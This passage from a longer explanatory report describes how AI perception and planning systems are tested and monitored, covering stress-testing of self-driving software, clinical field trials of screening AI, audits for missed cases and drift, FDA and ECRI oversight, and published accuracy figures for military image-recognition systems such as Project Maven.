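Researchers had mostly tried these searches on simple research software. *Importance Sampling and PCA for Finding Failures in Commercial Autonomous Vehicles* (Warner, Eddy and colleagues, 2026) applied two of them to the planning software of a commercial self-driving truck. Three members of the team work for Torc Robotics, a self-driving truck company that supported the study. In the simulation, a car cuts in front of the truck on a highway. The planner received the car's position with random errors, so the test didn't include the truck's own perception software.

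Each search first trained on 1,000 runs. The table gives the July 2026 results from the runs that followed.

| Method | Runs | Collisions | Computing cost per collision |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary simulation | 2,000 | 0% | none found |
| Adaptive stress testing | 300 | 94.6% | $0.02 |
| Diffusion sampling | 300 | 3.1% | $0.52 |

The commercial planner was far harder to make collide than a standard mathematical model of a driver, which collided in 40.1% of ordinary runs. Adaptive stress testing was much better at producing collisions, but it used much less likely errors. The collisions from diffusion sampling involved errors about as likely as those in ordinary runs.

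Neither percentage is a failure rate on the road, because both searches deliberately made harmful errors more common and Warner and colleagues didn't reweight the results. By the rule of three, the 2,000 ordinary runs put the collision rate below about 0.15%, but only for this one scene and the assumed errors. Estimating a rate on the road would also require knowing how often such cut-ins happen and what errors the truck's real sensors make.

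The researchers didn't measure those sensors. They assumed normally distributed errors that grow with distance. In metres, the standard deviations are

lengthwise: 1 + 0.02 × distance ahead

sideways: 0.2 + 0.00625 × distance to the side

For a car 50 metres ahead and 4 metres to the side, that means typical errors of 2 metres lengthwise and about 0.2 metres sideways. Warner and colleagues treat these errors as an upper limit, and argue that a truck whose sensors stay within it should be at least as safe as the simulation suggests.

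The argument is weaker for errors that persist. A camera misaligned by a quarter of a degree shifts a car 50 metres ahead by about 0.2 metres. An error of that size is ordinary in this model, but on the road it would stay on the same side all day. The model draws a new error at each moment, so the chance of 20 in a row on one given side is about one in a million, the same as for 20 heads in a row. Such a sequence could be routine for a truck with a slightly misaligned camera.

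Diffusion sampling produced nine collisions and ten near misses. Warner and colleagues classified four of the collisions as unavoidable, because preventing them would have required braking harder than 7 metres per second squared, the truck's limit. They attributed the other five to the planner. The planner may also be responsible for some of the first four, since earlier braking might have prevented them. On average, the required braking passed that limit only 0.23 seconds before impact, while the time to collision had fallen below 1.5 seconds about 2.2 seconds before impact.

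A search for failures can easily create scenes that no vehicle could survive. Li, Sifakis and colleagues (2025), in *Testing Autonomous Driving Systems*, argue that most methods for generating critical scenes ignore what the tested vehicle can physically do, and so reject systems unfairly. They also dispute the assumption that a system which passes a hard test will pass an easier one, which didn't hold for most of the eight open autopilots they tested. Any search that works towards failures through near misses may therefore overlook failures in scenes that look easy.

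Knowing the pattern of errors behind collisions is more useful for fixing software than knowing how many collisions occurred. Warner and colleagues grouped 300 collisions from adaptive stress testing into three patterns of error and found that lengthwise errors mattered more than sideways ones. Replaying the patterns caused collisions again in every scene they tried. The search had also added unnecessary errors, first shifting the car's apparent position to the right when only a shift to the left was needed for a collision.

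### Generated traffic

A test with one truck and one car is small, whereas TeraSim, an open-source simulator from the University of Michigan, surrounds the tested vehicle with traffic. *TeraSim* (Sun, Yan and colleagues, 2025) describes an ordinary mode that imitates recorded driving and a hostile mode that makes dangerous behaviour more common.

Liu, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Behavioral Safety Assessment towards Large-scale Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, explain how the hostile mode works. At each moment, the simulator scores every manoeuvre that a nearby vehicle could make:

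danger = how often drivers make the manoeuvre × chance that it causes a crash

The simulator picks the vehicle with the highest total and makes that vehicle's dangerous manoeuvres up to 3,000 times as likely, while the others drive normally. Suppose a driver has a 1 in 100,000 chance of running a red light at that moment. The simulator raises the chance to 3%, and if the driver does run the light, it divides the run's weight by 3,000. If this happens twice in one run, a crash in that run counts as one nine-millionth of a crash.

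Liu and colleagues used this method on Autoware, an open-source driving system, over about 3,500 laps of a simulated test town. They estimated one crash every 330 miles, about 1,000 times the rate for human drivers in Michigan. They bypassed Autoware's perception and gave it the true position of every object, so perception errors can't explain the crashes. Autoware might have crashed more often using its own perception.

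The estimate also depends on the simulated drivers. They crashed 2.93 times per million miles, close to the real rate of 3.00, but the researchers had tuned the drivers' lapses of attention to match crash records, so the agreement isn't independent evidence of realism. Sun and colleagues report a higher crash rate for Autoware, 0.00416 per mile, which they put at about 2,000 times the human rate. Both teams report 936 hours of computing, so they may have analysed many of the same runs with different exclusions and a different human baseline.

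TeraSim can miss failure regions too. When it estimates the chance of a crash, it assumes that the tested car reacts like a human driver. If the software fails in a situation that people handle easily, the simulator won't necessarily make that situation more common. Long runs in varied traffic can still reveal such faults. In one run, another car edged into a roundabout, and Autoware planned a new path and then got stuck. Autoware's developers fixed the bug, but the bug wouldn't have affected the crash rate, which excludes runs where the car got stuck.

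Sun and colleagues say TeraSim can also use dense reinforcement learning to decide when to introduce danger, and that this speeds up crash-rate estimates by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. Most moments in traffic are uneventful, and a learning program learns almost nothing from them. Dense reinforcement learning removes them from the training data and joins the critical ones together. The speed-up matters most for systems that rarely crash. Ordinary simulation would soon find crashes in software that crashes once every 330 miles, but not in software that matches human drivers, who crash once every 330,000 miles.

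### Damaged images and unusual scenes

None of these searches required the software to interpret images. The simplest way to test perception is to run the real detector on images damaged by a known amount, like those in ImageNet-C.

*Operational Risk Factors in Computer Vision*, a guide to NRTK, an open toolkit for testing vision systems on simulated image damage, lists 20 conditions that can impair such systems. For half of them, including vibration, poor focus, water on the lens and haze, it names a function that simulates the effect. It names none for clouds, night mode, an unfamiliar viewing angle or corrupted video. Several of the conditions without a function, such as an unstable frame rate, affect a sequence of frames, so altering single images can't reproduce them.

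Degradation tests can also yield a rate if engineers know how common each condition is. Suppose a detector misses 5% of pedestrians in clear air, 15% in light haze and 40% in thick haze. With equal numbers of images for each, the average miss rate is 20%. If the air is clear 95% of the time, with light haze 4% of the time and thick haze 1%, the reweighted rate is

0.95 × 5% + 0.04 × 15% + 0.01 × 40% = 5.75%

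This method is importance sampling with three conditions. It works only if the simulated haze corresponds to a known thickness of real haze, and Pettersen and Zhu's fog settings did not correspond to one.

Collections of unusual driving scenes don't rely on artificially damaged data, and those that keep the original camera and lidar recordings test perception on real data. But the share of these scenes that a system fails isn't its failure rate on the road. Participants in *In the Driver's Seat* said that existing scenario databases may not capture the variety of real traffic. They added recorded and generated scenes but had no established method for deciding when they had enough.

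Some collections of test scenarios contain only the movements of vehicles and people, so they test planning. Liu and colleagues built one with 14 kinds of scene. For cut-ins, they took distances and speeds from 11,701 real examples, graded them by how hard the car would have to brake, and left out the trivial and impossible cases. The driving software Autoware passed six of the 14 kinds. It avoided pedestrians in all 50 cases at a crosswalk but hit them in 26 of 33 cases elsewhere. It was given the pedestrians' true positions, so better cameras wouldn't have prevented these collisions.

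Liu and colleagues also took a Tesla to a test track, where it had to rely on its own sensors. It stopped for a dummy car or a dummy child in all ten cases, but ten successes are compatible with a failure rate as high as 26%.

### Real detectors in a simulated world

*On the Assessment of Sensitivity of Autonomous Vehicle Perception* reports tests of five real detectors on simulated camera images from a virtual car driving towards a stop sign at 30 miles per hour. The researchers varied cloud, rain, fog and the sun's height and direction, with three settings for each, and hid the sign to four degrees. This made 3⁵ × 4 = 972 scenes, and a second round with harsher conditions added 1,056.

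A scene counted as safe if the detectors' average confidence reached 0.75 before the car was 25.55 metres from the sign, its stopping distance on a dry road. Fog and a low sun were the most harmful weather settings, but one scene was unsafe even in clear weather because a parked ambulance hid part of the sign. Average confidence was near zero at the stopping distance and didn't reach 0.75 until the car was within about 13.5 metres.

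Engineers sometimes treat disagreement between detectors as a warning, but a monitor that looked only for disagreement would have missed two failures. In another clear scene, the researchers had altered the sign's colour, contrast and texture. The detectors' average confidence fell from about 0.65 to 0.15 as the car approached, and they agreed more closely as it fell. In the real-world run at 25 miles per hour, none of the five detected the sign at the stopping distance.

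Testing every combination soon becomes impractical. Ten settings for each of the five weather variables would have made 400,000 scenes. The researchers suggest random sampling, or a search that starts from the scenes where the detectors did worst. The methods in the truck test could in principle be used for such a search, although rendering an image for every moment would make each run require more computation.

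### Does a simulated failure happen on the road?

A failure on simulated images may come from the detector or the simulator. The five detectors were trained on real photographs, but the simulator, CARLA, doesn't produce photorealistic images. Its weather is simplified, and its camera has no motion blur at high speed. Simulated failure rates could therefore be too high because of unrealistic fog, or too low because of the missing blur. The two real-world runs support the general finding that a partly hidden sign delays detection, but they are too few to confirm the simulated rates.

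Warner and colleagues didn't investigate this gap for the truck. Their simulator only had to get the movements of two vehicles right, which is easier than reproducing what a camera sees. People from nine companies in six countries, interviewed for *In the Driver's Seat*, similarly said that a simulator can be good enough for testing planning but unsuitable for testing perception. Shadows, reflections and sensor behaviour, they said, are difficult or expensive to reproduce.

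The companies are trying to narrow the gap with techniques such as 3D Gaussian splatting, which rebuilds a real scene from photographs so that engineers can view it from new positions. Participants said it still reproduces reflections, materials and objects that change shape poorly. A search for the most dangerous scene may also find one that would never occur in traffic, and participants found realism especially hard to judge in camera images and lidar data.

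Engineers can check a simulator by recording a real drive, rebuilding the same scene, and comparing the detector's output on both versions frame by frame. If the detector loses a sign at 30 metres in one and 15 metres in the other, the simulator isn't fit for estimating detection distance. The comparison works only for recorded scenes, and one participant described critical failures that appeared only occasionally and were difficult to reproduce under identical conditions.

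### Conditions nobody put in the model

Every search in this section explores a model that people wrote, so it can't find failures that depend on conditions they left out. If the model contains no smoke, no search will find the fault that sent a Zoox car into a fire scene. A simulator without remote assistants can't show what happens when an assistant gives a car the wrong answer about a school bus. In the importance sampling formula, p(x) is zero for these missing conditions, so they add nothing to the estimated failure rate, however often they occur on the road.

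Suppose a thorough search shows that a robotaxi fails on one trip in a million under the modelled conditions. If one trip in 1,000 involves a condition outside the model, and the car fails on 10% of those trips, they add 100 failures per million trips. The true rate is then about 100 times the estimate, and a longer search won't reveal the difference. Companies in the interview study add new scenes from their vehicles' logs, but this adds a scene only after a vehicle has encountered it.

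## What do field trials and monitoring show that a benchmark cannot?

A field trial is a planned test with the real users, equipment and surroundings. It can reveal problems that nobody thought to simulate, such as a badly lit room or a slow internet connection. Google ran into both when it tested an eye-disease detector in Thailand.

### Eye screening in Thai clinics

Diabetes can damage the retina and cause blindness if nobody catches the damage early. Thailand had around 4.5 million people with diabetes and only 200 retinal specialists, according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's medical AI was super accurate in a lab* (2020). Nurses photographed patients' eyes and sent the pictures to a specialist elsewhere, and the result could take up to ten weeks. Google's software was more than 90% accurate and could in principle give a result within ten minutes. *Deep learning versus human graders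 for classifying diabetic retinopathy severity* (Ruamviboonsuk, Krause and colleagues, 2019) describes an earlier test on Thai images that left out pictures too poor to grade.

Clinics can't leave out patients whose images are poor. Beede, Baylor and colleagues (2020), in *A Human-Centered Evaluation of a Deep Learning System Deployed in Clinics*, observed and interviewed nurses at 11 clinics that used the software. Google had designed the software to reject low-quality images to protect its accuracy. The nurses were photographing dozens of patients an hour, often in poor light, and the software rejected more than a fifth of the images. Patients with a rejected image had to see a specialist at another clinic on another day, even if the nurse saw no sign of disease. The software also ran on remote servers, so a slow connection held up the queue. One nurse said her clinic had screened only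 ten patients in its first two hours.

When software rejects images, a clinic can find a smaller share of disease even though the software's measured accuracy stays the same. Suppose 100 patients have the disease, the software rejects the images of 21, and it detects 90% of the other 79, or about 71 patients. If half of the 21 see a specialist who misses nobody, the clinic finds about 82 in total. The software's detection rate would still be 90% in a test that excluded poor images.

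Beede and colleagues did their fieldwork alongside a study of the software's accuracy, probably *Real-time diabetic retinopathy screening by deep learning* (Raumviboonsuk, Nganthavee and colleagues, 2022). That study covered 7,651 patients at nine sites. For disease that threatened sight, the software had a recall of 91.4% and a false positive rate of 4.6%. The specialists who checked every image as a safeguard had a recall of 84.8% and almost the same false positive rate. So the software was accurate in these clinics, and most of the problems arose in the steps around it. Nearly a third of the patients were referred, for reasons that included unusable images and poor eyesight as well as disease. The study had no comparison group, so it can't show whether the software led to more treatment or saved anyone's sight.

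### The Swedish mammography trial

Sweden's trial did have a comparison group. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to breast screening with or without AI support. Two radiologists read each mammogram in the comparison group, as is standard in Europe. In the AI group, software first estimated the risk of cancer. One radiologist then read the low-risk mammograms and two read the high-risk ones, with suspicious areas highlighted by the software.

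The researchers followed the women for two years and counted interval cancers, which doctors diagnose after a clear screening and before the next one is due. *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026) reports the results, and ecancer's *AI-supported mammography screening results in fewer aggressive and advanced breast cancers* (2026) gives the raw counts.

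| | With AI | Without AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Women analysed | 53,043 | 52,872 |
| Cancers found at screening | 338 | 262 |
| Interval cancers | 82 | 93 |
| Recall | 80.5% | 73.8% |
| False positive rate | 1.5% | 1.5% |

Recall here is the number of cancers found at screening divided by all cancers in the first two rows of counts, for example 338 / (338 + 82). The trial's main aim was to rule out an increase in interval cancers of more than 20% with AI support, which is more modest than raising recall. The interval cancer rate was 12% lower with AI, and the 95% confidence interval ran from 35% lower to 18% higher. This meets the aim but doesn't show that AI reduced interval cancers.

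Most of the gain in recall came from the 76 extra cancers found at screening. If the AI group had found those and still had 93 interval cancers, its recall would have been 78.4%. Some of the extra cancers may never have caused harm, and finding such a cancer raises recall without helping the patient. Experts raised this problem, called overdiagnosis, when the interim results came out, in reactions collected by the Science Media Centre. It is less worrying because recall rose for invasive cancers but not for those still confined to where they started, and because the AI group had fewer large or aggressive interval cancers. Longer follow-up would give a clearer estimate of how many of the extra cancers were overdiagnosed.

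The trial provides much stronger evidence than a benchmark score that performance can carry over to real use. The software worked on ordinary screening appointments, and radiologists had to act on its output. The two-year follow-up revealed many cancers that everyone had missed at screening. Because AI support was assigned at random, differences in patients or equipment are unlikely to explain the higher recall.

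The trial also had a good fallback, because at least one radiologist read every mammogram. A woman whose image the software couldn't read reliably still got an answer, unlike a patient in Thailand whose photograph was too dark. For the same reason, the trial doesn't show that the software would reach a recall of 80.5% by itself.

The result comes from one country, one type of mammography machine and radiologists with moderate to high experience. The machine matters because *AI performance varies considerably across mammography devices* (2026) found large differences between machines. The trial also tested only one product, Transpara 1.7.0 (Hall, 2026, *Large Mammography Study Suggests Adjunctive AI May Have an Impact*). Screening ended three years before the results appeared, and a hospital that buys a newer version gets software that the trial didn't test.

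### From silent running to staged release

A randomised trial is slow and expensive, and starting one with software that might not work at all would be reckless. Developers can run cheaper tests first and then release the system gradually.

| Stage | What happens | What it can establish | What it can't establish |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Silent running | The system processes live cases, but nobody acts on its output | Whether it works with local equipment, and how often it raises alerts | How people respond to it |
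| Supervised use | Staff see the output, and a person checks each decision | How the system affects the work, and which errors staff catch | What would have happened without it |
| Randomised trial | Chance decides which cases get the system | Its effect on outcomes, compared with existing practice | Its effect in other places or after an update |
| Staged release | A few sites get it first, and more follow if results stay good | Whether performance holds in more varied conditions | Whether a rare or slow-developing failure is still to come |

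Google ran a different mammography system silently at 12 screening sites in London in the winter of 2023–24. Kelly, Wilson and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnostic accuracy, fairness and clinical implementation of AI for breast cancer screening*, had chosen its thresholds using older images, mostly from 2016. After two weeks, they looked at how many women the system would have called back for more tests. (Screening services call this the "recall rate", which is unrelated to recall in the sense of cancers found.)

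| Share of women called back | Service 1 | Service 2 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| System, original threshold | 11.3% | 12.3% |
| First human reader, same period | 3.8% | 5.3% |
| System, new threshold | 6.7% | 10% |
| First human reader, same period | 4.7% | 4.7% |

A higher cancer rate can't explain call-back rates above 11%, since doctors found cancer in only 0.8% of the women. The system still ranked mammograms as well as before, with an AUC of 0.98, but the old threshold no longer suited the images. Newer machines were one likely cause. In the older data, the system had called back 10.9% of women scanned on a newer model from one manufacturer and 6.3% of those scanned on its predecessor. Kelly and colleagues wanted the system's call-back rate to exceed the first human reader's by no more than two percentage points. The new threshold met this limit at one service but not the other.

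The radiologists never saw the system's output during these weeks, so it caused no unnecessary callbacks. That is the main advantage of silent running, but it also means the test couldn't show how radiologists would respond to the system's advice. A companion study, *Impact of using artificial intelligence as a second reader in breast screening* (2026), examined this with past cases by having 22 mammogram readers settle disagreements between a human reader and the AI. They removed many false positives but also overruled the AI on 93 women who had cancer, according to Xi and Golden (2026), in *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*. Most of these cancers were hard to spot and were found only later. Supervision can therefore remove correct detections along with mistakes, and a supervised trial measures the combined performance of the system and its supervisors.

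Staged release limits how many people a bad version can affect, which is useful when one update can change a whole fleet of cars. But each stage may include too few important cases to reveal a problem. Suppose an update doubles a cancer detector's miss rate from 10% to 20%, and the first stage includes 50 patients with cancer. If the hospital stops the release at ten or more misses, it would stop an update that kept the miss rate at 10% only 2.5% of the time, but it would let the bad update continue 44% of the time. The hospital would also have to wait for the missed cancers to come to light before it could count them.

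### Detecting changed and unfamiliar inputs

Conditions keep changing after release, so the system needs monitoring. The simplest kind tracks properties that can be measured without knowing the correct answers, such as image brightness, the type of scanner or the share of cases that raise an alert. Engineers call a gradual change in these properties drift. Kelly and colleagues, for example, used the call-back rate because they didn't yet know which women had cancer.

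This works well for large changes. A service that screens 400 women a week and normally calls back 5% would expect 20 call-backs, and chance alone would usually keep the number between 12 and 28. A jump to 12% would mean 48 call-backs, which staff would notice within a week. A fall in recall is much harder to detect. The same service would see about three women with cancer a week, so a drop in recall from 90% to 70% would add fewer than one missed cancer a week. Smaller groups of patients take even longer to assess. Kelly and colleagues estimate that checking performance properly for one ethnic or age group requires 150 to 200 cancers found at screening, and their whole silent run had 73.

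Monitoring of this kind assumes that a harmful change will alter the property being tracked. But the alert rate, for example, can stay the same while a system misses more real targets and raises more false alerts. Harmless changes can also trigger the monitor. Someone therefore still has to label some recent cases.

Other methods examine one input at a time. Lin, Haghighat and colleagues (2025), in *Intra-Class Probabilistic Embeddings for Uncertainty Estimation in Vision-Language Models*, start from the numbers that a network computes to describe each image. For every class, they fit a multidimensional bell curve to these numbers for the training images. When the network calls a new picture a husky, they calculate how typical the picture is of huskies compared with the other classes, and combine this with the network's usual confidence:

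uncertainty = 1 − (usual confidence + typicality) / 2

With a confidence of 0.95 and a typicality of 0.90, the uncertainty is 0.075. If the typicality is only 0.10, the uncertainty rises to 0.475, and the software could send the picture to a person. On five image collections, this method caught errors better than the alternatives tested, and as few as ten training images per class were enough.

The method assumes that field images produce roughly the same kinds of numbers as the training images, although Lin, Haghighat and colleagues found that it tolerated moderate differences. Because typicality compares the known classes with one another, an object that belongs to none of them could still look like a good match for the nearest one. An image can also seem typical for the wrong reason. If an X-ray model relies on a hospital's metal markers, a new patient's X-ray with the usual marker would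 seem typical.

Flagging an unfamiliar input also helps only if someone can deal with it. A radiologist in the same building can read a flagged scan in minutes, but the Thai clinics had to send patients to another town or district.

### Estimating accuracy without labels

A well-calibrated system's average confidence is an estimate of its accuracy. If it gives 1,000 answers with an average confidence of 0.92, about 920 should be correct. The quality of the estimate depends on how well the system is calibrated under current conditions. On random backgrounds, the confidence scores of the classifier that recognised cows by the grass would badly overestimate its accuracy.

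Cars with two kinds of sensor offer another approach, since one can check the other. If lidar reports a pedestrian and the camera doesn't, at least one of them has made a mistake. A car can slow down when this happens, and engineers can save the recording and label it later. They can also use the disagreements to estimate how much each sensor misses. Suppose the camera is just as likely to find the objects that lidar misses as the ones it finds. Then

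camera recall = objects found by both / all objects found by lidar

*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* makes it possible to test this assumption, because it uses one driving dataset in which people had labelled every object. The researchers ran a camera detector and a lidar detector separately on 187,544 objects from that dataset.

| Found by | Share of objects |
| --- | --- |
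| Both | 37.8% |
| Camera only | 8.6% |
| Lidar only | 22.4% |
| Neither | 31.2% |

The formula gives a camera recall of 37.8 / (37.8 + 22.4), or 63%. The true figure was 37.8 + 8.6, or 46%. The camera detector missed 53.6% of all objects and the lidar detector missed 39.8%, so if their misses had been independent, both detectors would have missed about 21% of objects, instead of 31%. Distance explains much of this gap. Both detectors missed 5% of objects within 10 metres and 58% of those beyond 50 metres, because a distant object covers few camera pixels and returns few lidar reflections.

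These percentages overstate how many objects a real car would miss. A detection counted only if its box overlapped the true one by enough, and a car would normally combine data from both sensors to detect objects. But disagreement between the sensors still can't reveal an object that both miss, and dense fog or smoke could affect both at once.

### Missed events and how to audit for them

False alarms are easier to notice than misses because an alarm prompts someone to check. A radiologist examines the scan, or an officer stops the wrong person, and the mistake leaves a record. A miss prompts no check at the time, so the patient goes home or the wanted person walks through the station.

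Kelly and colleagues could count misses in their older data because they had 39 months of follow-up on 115,973 women. The system's recall depended heavily on which cancers they included.

| Cancers | Number | Found by the system |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Found at the original screening | 876 | 91.3% |
| Diagnosed before the next screening | 336 | 25.0% |
| Found at the next screening | 789 | 25.1% |
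| All | 2,001 | 54.1% |

A hospital that compared the system only with its own radiologists' findings would have reported a recall of 91%, because it would not yet have had a record of the cancers that the radiologists also missed. The 54% isn't quite a fair measure either, because some of the cancers found later may have been too small to see at the time. The first human reader found 44% of the same cancers.

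The imbalance can also make a system worse over time, because engineers raise the threshold when users complain about false alarms. In the earlier police example, moving to a false positive rate of 0.01% removed 90 false alerts but let one or two more wanted people through. Officers would notice the drop in false alerts but not the people they missed. On a battlefield, feedback about missed targets can be even harder to get.

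The most direct remedy is to audit a random sample of the cases without an alert. For example, if a system screens 100,000 patients and raises 5,000 alerts, doctors could check every alert and a random 1% of the other cases.

| | Cases | Checked | Disease found | Weight | Estimated patients with disease |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Alert | 5,000 | 5,000 | 800 | 1 | 800 |
| No alert | 95,000 | 950 | 2 | 100 | 200 |

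Each patient found in the 1% sample stands for 100 patients, so

recall = 800 / (800 + 2 × 100) = 80%

Someone who forgot the weights would calculate 800 / 802, or 99.8%.

The 80% estimate is rough because it rests on two missed patients. The exact method used for Waymo's crash counts gives a 95% interval of 0.24 to 7.2 for a count of two. That corresponds to between 24 and about 720 missed patients, and a recall of 53% to 97%. Finding 25 missed patients would reduce the typical error in the estimated total to about 20%, but would take around 12,000 checks.

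The estimate improves if the doctors check a larger share of the cases that almost triggered an alert. Suppose 5,000 of the cases without an alert scored just below the threshold, and these include 160 of the 200 missed patients. The doctors could check 10% of these, giving each a weight of 10, and 0.5% of the other 90,000, giving each a weight of 200. That is still 950 checks in all, but the typical error in the estimated number of missed patients would fall from about 141 to 98. They should still check some low-scoring cases, since those include the patients the system was most confidently wrong about.

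An audit is reliable only if the sample within each group is random and the checkers are right. If doctors rechecking the images recognised only half of the missed disease, the number of missed patients would be 400, not 200, and recall would be 67%. For breast cancer, a later diagnosis is therefore a better check than a second look at the same image.

Some screening programmes have tested designs of this kind. Retinal Physician's *AI screening for diabetic retinopathy* describes an evaluation of 20,258 eye screenings in England in which software took over the first round of grading. People assessed every positive case and a random 10% of the negative ones. Each missed case in that sample counts as only 10 in the estimate, which is therefore much steadier than one from a 1% sample.

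### Incident reports and the FDA's position

Incident reports can reveal failures that nobody knew to look for in an audit, because a nurse or driver can describe something that no test included. In August 2026, the US patient-safety organisation ECRI extended its problem-reporting network to AI errors in patient care and asked hospitals for more data (ECRI, 2026). *ECRI Calls on Health Systems to Report Clinical AI Errors and Malfunctions* (Pennic, 2026) describes the lack of such data as a critical gap.

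Reports can't supply a failure rate, though. An error is reported only if someone recognises it, realises that software contributed to it and takes the time to report it. If staff recognise 10% of 200 missed diagnoses and report a fifth of those, the network receives four reports. A product with 12 reports may be worse than one with four, or it may have three times as many users, or users who notice and report more of its errors. To compare the two, the network would need to know how many patients each product was used on and how thoroughly each hospital reports errors.

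The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which authorises medical devices, accepts that testing before sale isn't enough. In draft guidance from January 2025, it warned that the performance of AI devices "may change or degrade over time" and said manufacturers should generally have a plan for monitoring it (HealthExec's *FDA to hopeful marketers of AI-equipped medical devices*). It later asked for comments on how to measure performance in real use and what should trigger a response. In the FDA's view, current test methods don't effectively predict how devices will behave in changing, real-world settings (RAPS's *FDA seeks input on evaluating AI-enabled medical devices*).

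The FDA also lets manufacturers agree plans for some software changes in advance, so they don't need a new submission for each change. It published final guidance on these plans in August 2025, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices*. The plans make it easier to correct a device that has drifted, but they also mean a device may change several times after its original tests. In October 2026, the FDA listed guidance on AI among its priorities for fiscal year 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

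Most recently, ECRI announced on 3 December 2026 that the FDA had contracted it to monitor AI devices in hospitals. The FDA has authorised more than 1,600 such devices. *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure* (Yesil, 2026) reports that the project will analyse 12 months of data from participating hospitals and publish the results on public dashboards. Recruitment runs until March 2027, so the results will not be available for some time. Hospitals that volunteer to share data may also be better than average at noticing problems.

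Until then, manufacturers and hospitals must do most of the work. ECRI's Marcus Schabacker advised buyers to decide how they will detect failures and who has the authority to take a device offline (Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026)). For example, if a hospital calls back three times as many women as usual one morning, its staff need to know whom to contact.

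## What is known about perception errors in military use?

Armed forces publish much less about their perception systems than hospitals and robotaxi companies do. The public evidence consists of a few accuracy figures from officials and journalists, accounts of individual strikes, and outside groups' counts of civilian deaths.

### The Air Force missile recogniser

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson, a senior US Air Force intelligence officer, described a test of an experimental program for recognising missiles. According to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*, the program first performed well on data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at an oblique angle. It then received data from another sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly overhead, and was right only about 25% of the time, although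 it was 90% confident.

Objects can look very different from above. If a camera looks down at an angle *a* below the horizontal, then

apparent height = true height × cos(*a*)

Suppose a missile stands upright on its launcher and is 10 metres tall. From 30° it appears 8.7 metres tall, so its long outline is easy to see. From 80° it appears only 1.7 metres tall, and the image mostly shows the missile's tip and the top of the launcher. A network trained on the first view has learned little that helps with the second. (The angles are invented, since Simpson didn't give any.)

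The test changed the sensor and the number of missiles along with the angle, so it can't show how much of the drop came from the angle alone. The 25% could be either the share of missiles the program found or the share of its answers that were correct. Simpson was describing a test, although Military Times later wrote that the program got this score in real conditions. He blamed the training data and said the Air Force should keep developing such programs. The result is five years old and came from an experimental program, so it is weak evidence about the systems that armed forces use now.

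### Project Maven's accuracy

Project Maven, the Pentagon's best-known AI programme, began in April 2017 to automate the search for people, vehicles and other objects in drone video, which analysts had been doing by eye. Google supplied early algorithms but left after its employees protested. Palantir, a data software company, then built the Maven Smart System, which shows the detections on a map with other intelligence. More than 100,000 people now use the system (Harper, 2026, *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*).

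Much of what is public about Maven's early accuracy comes from *Project Maven*, a 2026 book by the Bloomberg journalist Katrina Manson. The first models went to US special forces in Somalia in late 2017. In *How the U.S. Military Learned to Embrace AI Warfare*, a review of the book, Kraus (2026) recounts that the operators found the software useless and disconnected it. They later found some uses for it, although more than half of its detections were wrong. Another review, *Point, click, destroy* (2026), reports that the software labelled clouds as flying school buses, and trees in Afghanistan as people.

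Part of the problem was that the software assessed each video frame separately. In an interview with Hendrix (2026), *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, Manson said that detections flickered on and off, which distracted the analysts. If a detector finds a person in 60% of frames, and the frames are independent, its box will stay on for ten frames in a row only 0.6% of the time. Neighbouring frames look alike, so they are not independent in practice, but a detector with a respectable score per frame can still be irritating to use.

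The most widely quoted comparison with people comes from a 2024 Bloomberg report. *NYT* (York, 2024), an article for the Kyiv Independent, gives Bloomberg's figures as 84% for soldiers identifying a tank and about 60% for Maven, falling to 30% in snow. *U.S. Deploys AI-Assisted Targeting*, another summary, refers to objects instead of tanks and says the people were analysts working with the 18th Airborne Corps, a US Army unit. It adds that the training data mostly showed deserts, which would help explain the lower accuracy in snow. But Airwars, a British group that monitors civilian harm in war, says in *The first civilian confirmed killed in an AI-assisted strike?* (2026) that accuracy can also fall below 30% in desert terrain such as western Iraq, where the weather can change the landscape abruptly.

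The table includes another set of figures from Manson's book, made public through The Intercept and Bot Mutiny's *Project Maven Somalia Civilian Deaths Rose, Airwars Data* (2026).

| System and conditions | Result | Origin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First Maven models, unfamiliar terrain | Below 30%, at times below 10% | Manson's book |
| Maven models in Afghanistan | 70% | Manson's book |
| The same models in the Philippines | 30% | Manson's book |
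| Air Force missile recogniser, new sensor and angle | About 25% | Simpson, 2021 |
| Maven in tests | About 60%, against 84% for people | Bloomberg, 2024 |
| Maven in snow | 30% | Bloomberg, 2024 |

None of these figures comes with a published test set or scoring rule, so readers can't tell how many images the testers used or how difficult the images were. The drop in the Philippines is still informative because it concerns the same models. Their training data showed people against dusty yellow ground, but in the Philippines people walked in front of thick green jungle.

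The percentages also leave out false alarms. *Point, click, destroy* reports that Maven was still producing ten incorrect detections per square kilometre long after its deployment in Ukraine. Suppose analysts search 100 square kilometres that contain 50 military vehicles. With a recall of 60%, the software finds 30 of them, but it also makes 1,000 incorrect detections, so its precision is about 3%. The recall and false-alarm figures come from different accounts and may describe different versions of the software, so 3% is only an illustration.

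No comparable figures seem to have been published since 2024. A more recent Air Force test, covered by Breaking Defense (2025), evaluated planning tools rather than perception. Image recognition has improved a lot since 2024, and Maven's current detectors are probably better than the ones in the table, but there is no public information on how much better they are or in what terrain.

### Barisha and the limits of strike records

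Without test results, outsiders have tried to learn from actual strikes. In October 2019, US special forces raided the compound of Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi, the leader of Islamic State, near the Syrian village of Barisha. *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose* (Shabibi, 2026), a joint investigation by The Intercept and Airwars, draws on Manson's book to describe Maven's part in the raid. Maven detected a vehicle that the military's human observers had missed, and the ground commander called in an attack on it.

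The survivor, Barakat, said he and two friends had been on their way home from work at an olive press. The friends died, and Barakat lost his right arm. The US military rejected his claim of harm. It opened a second review after the broadcaster NPR investigated the case, but never released the results.

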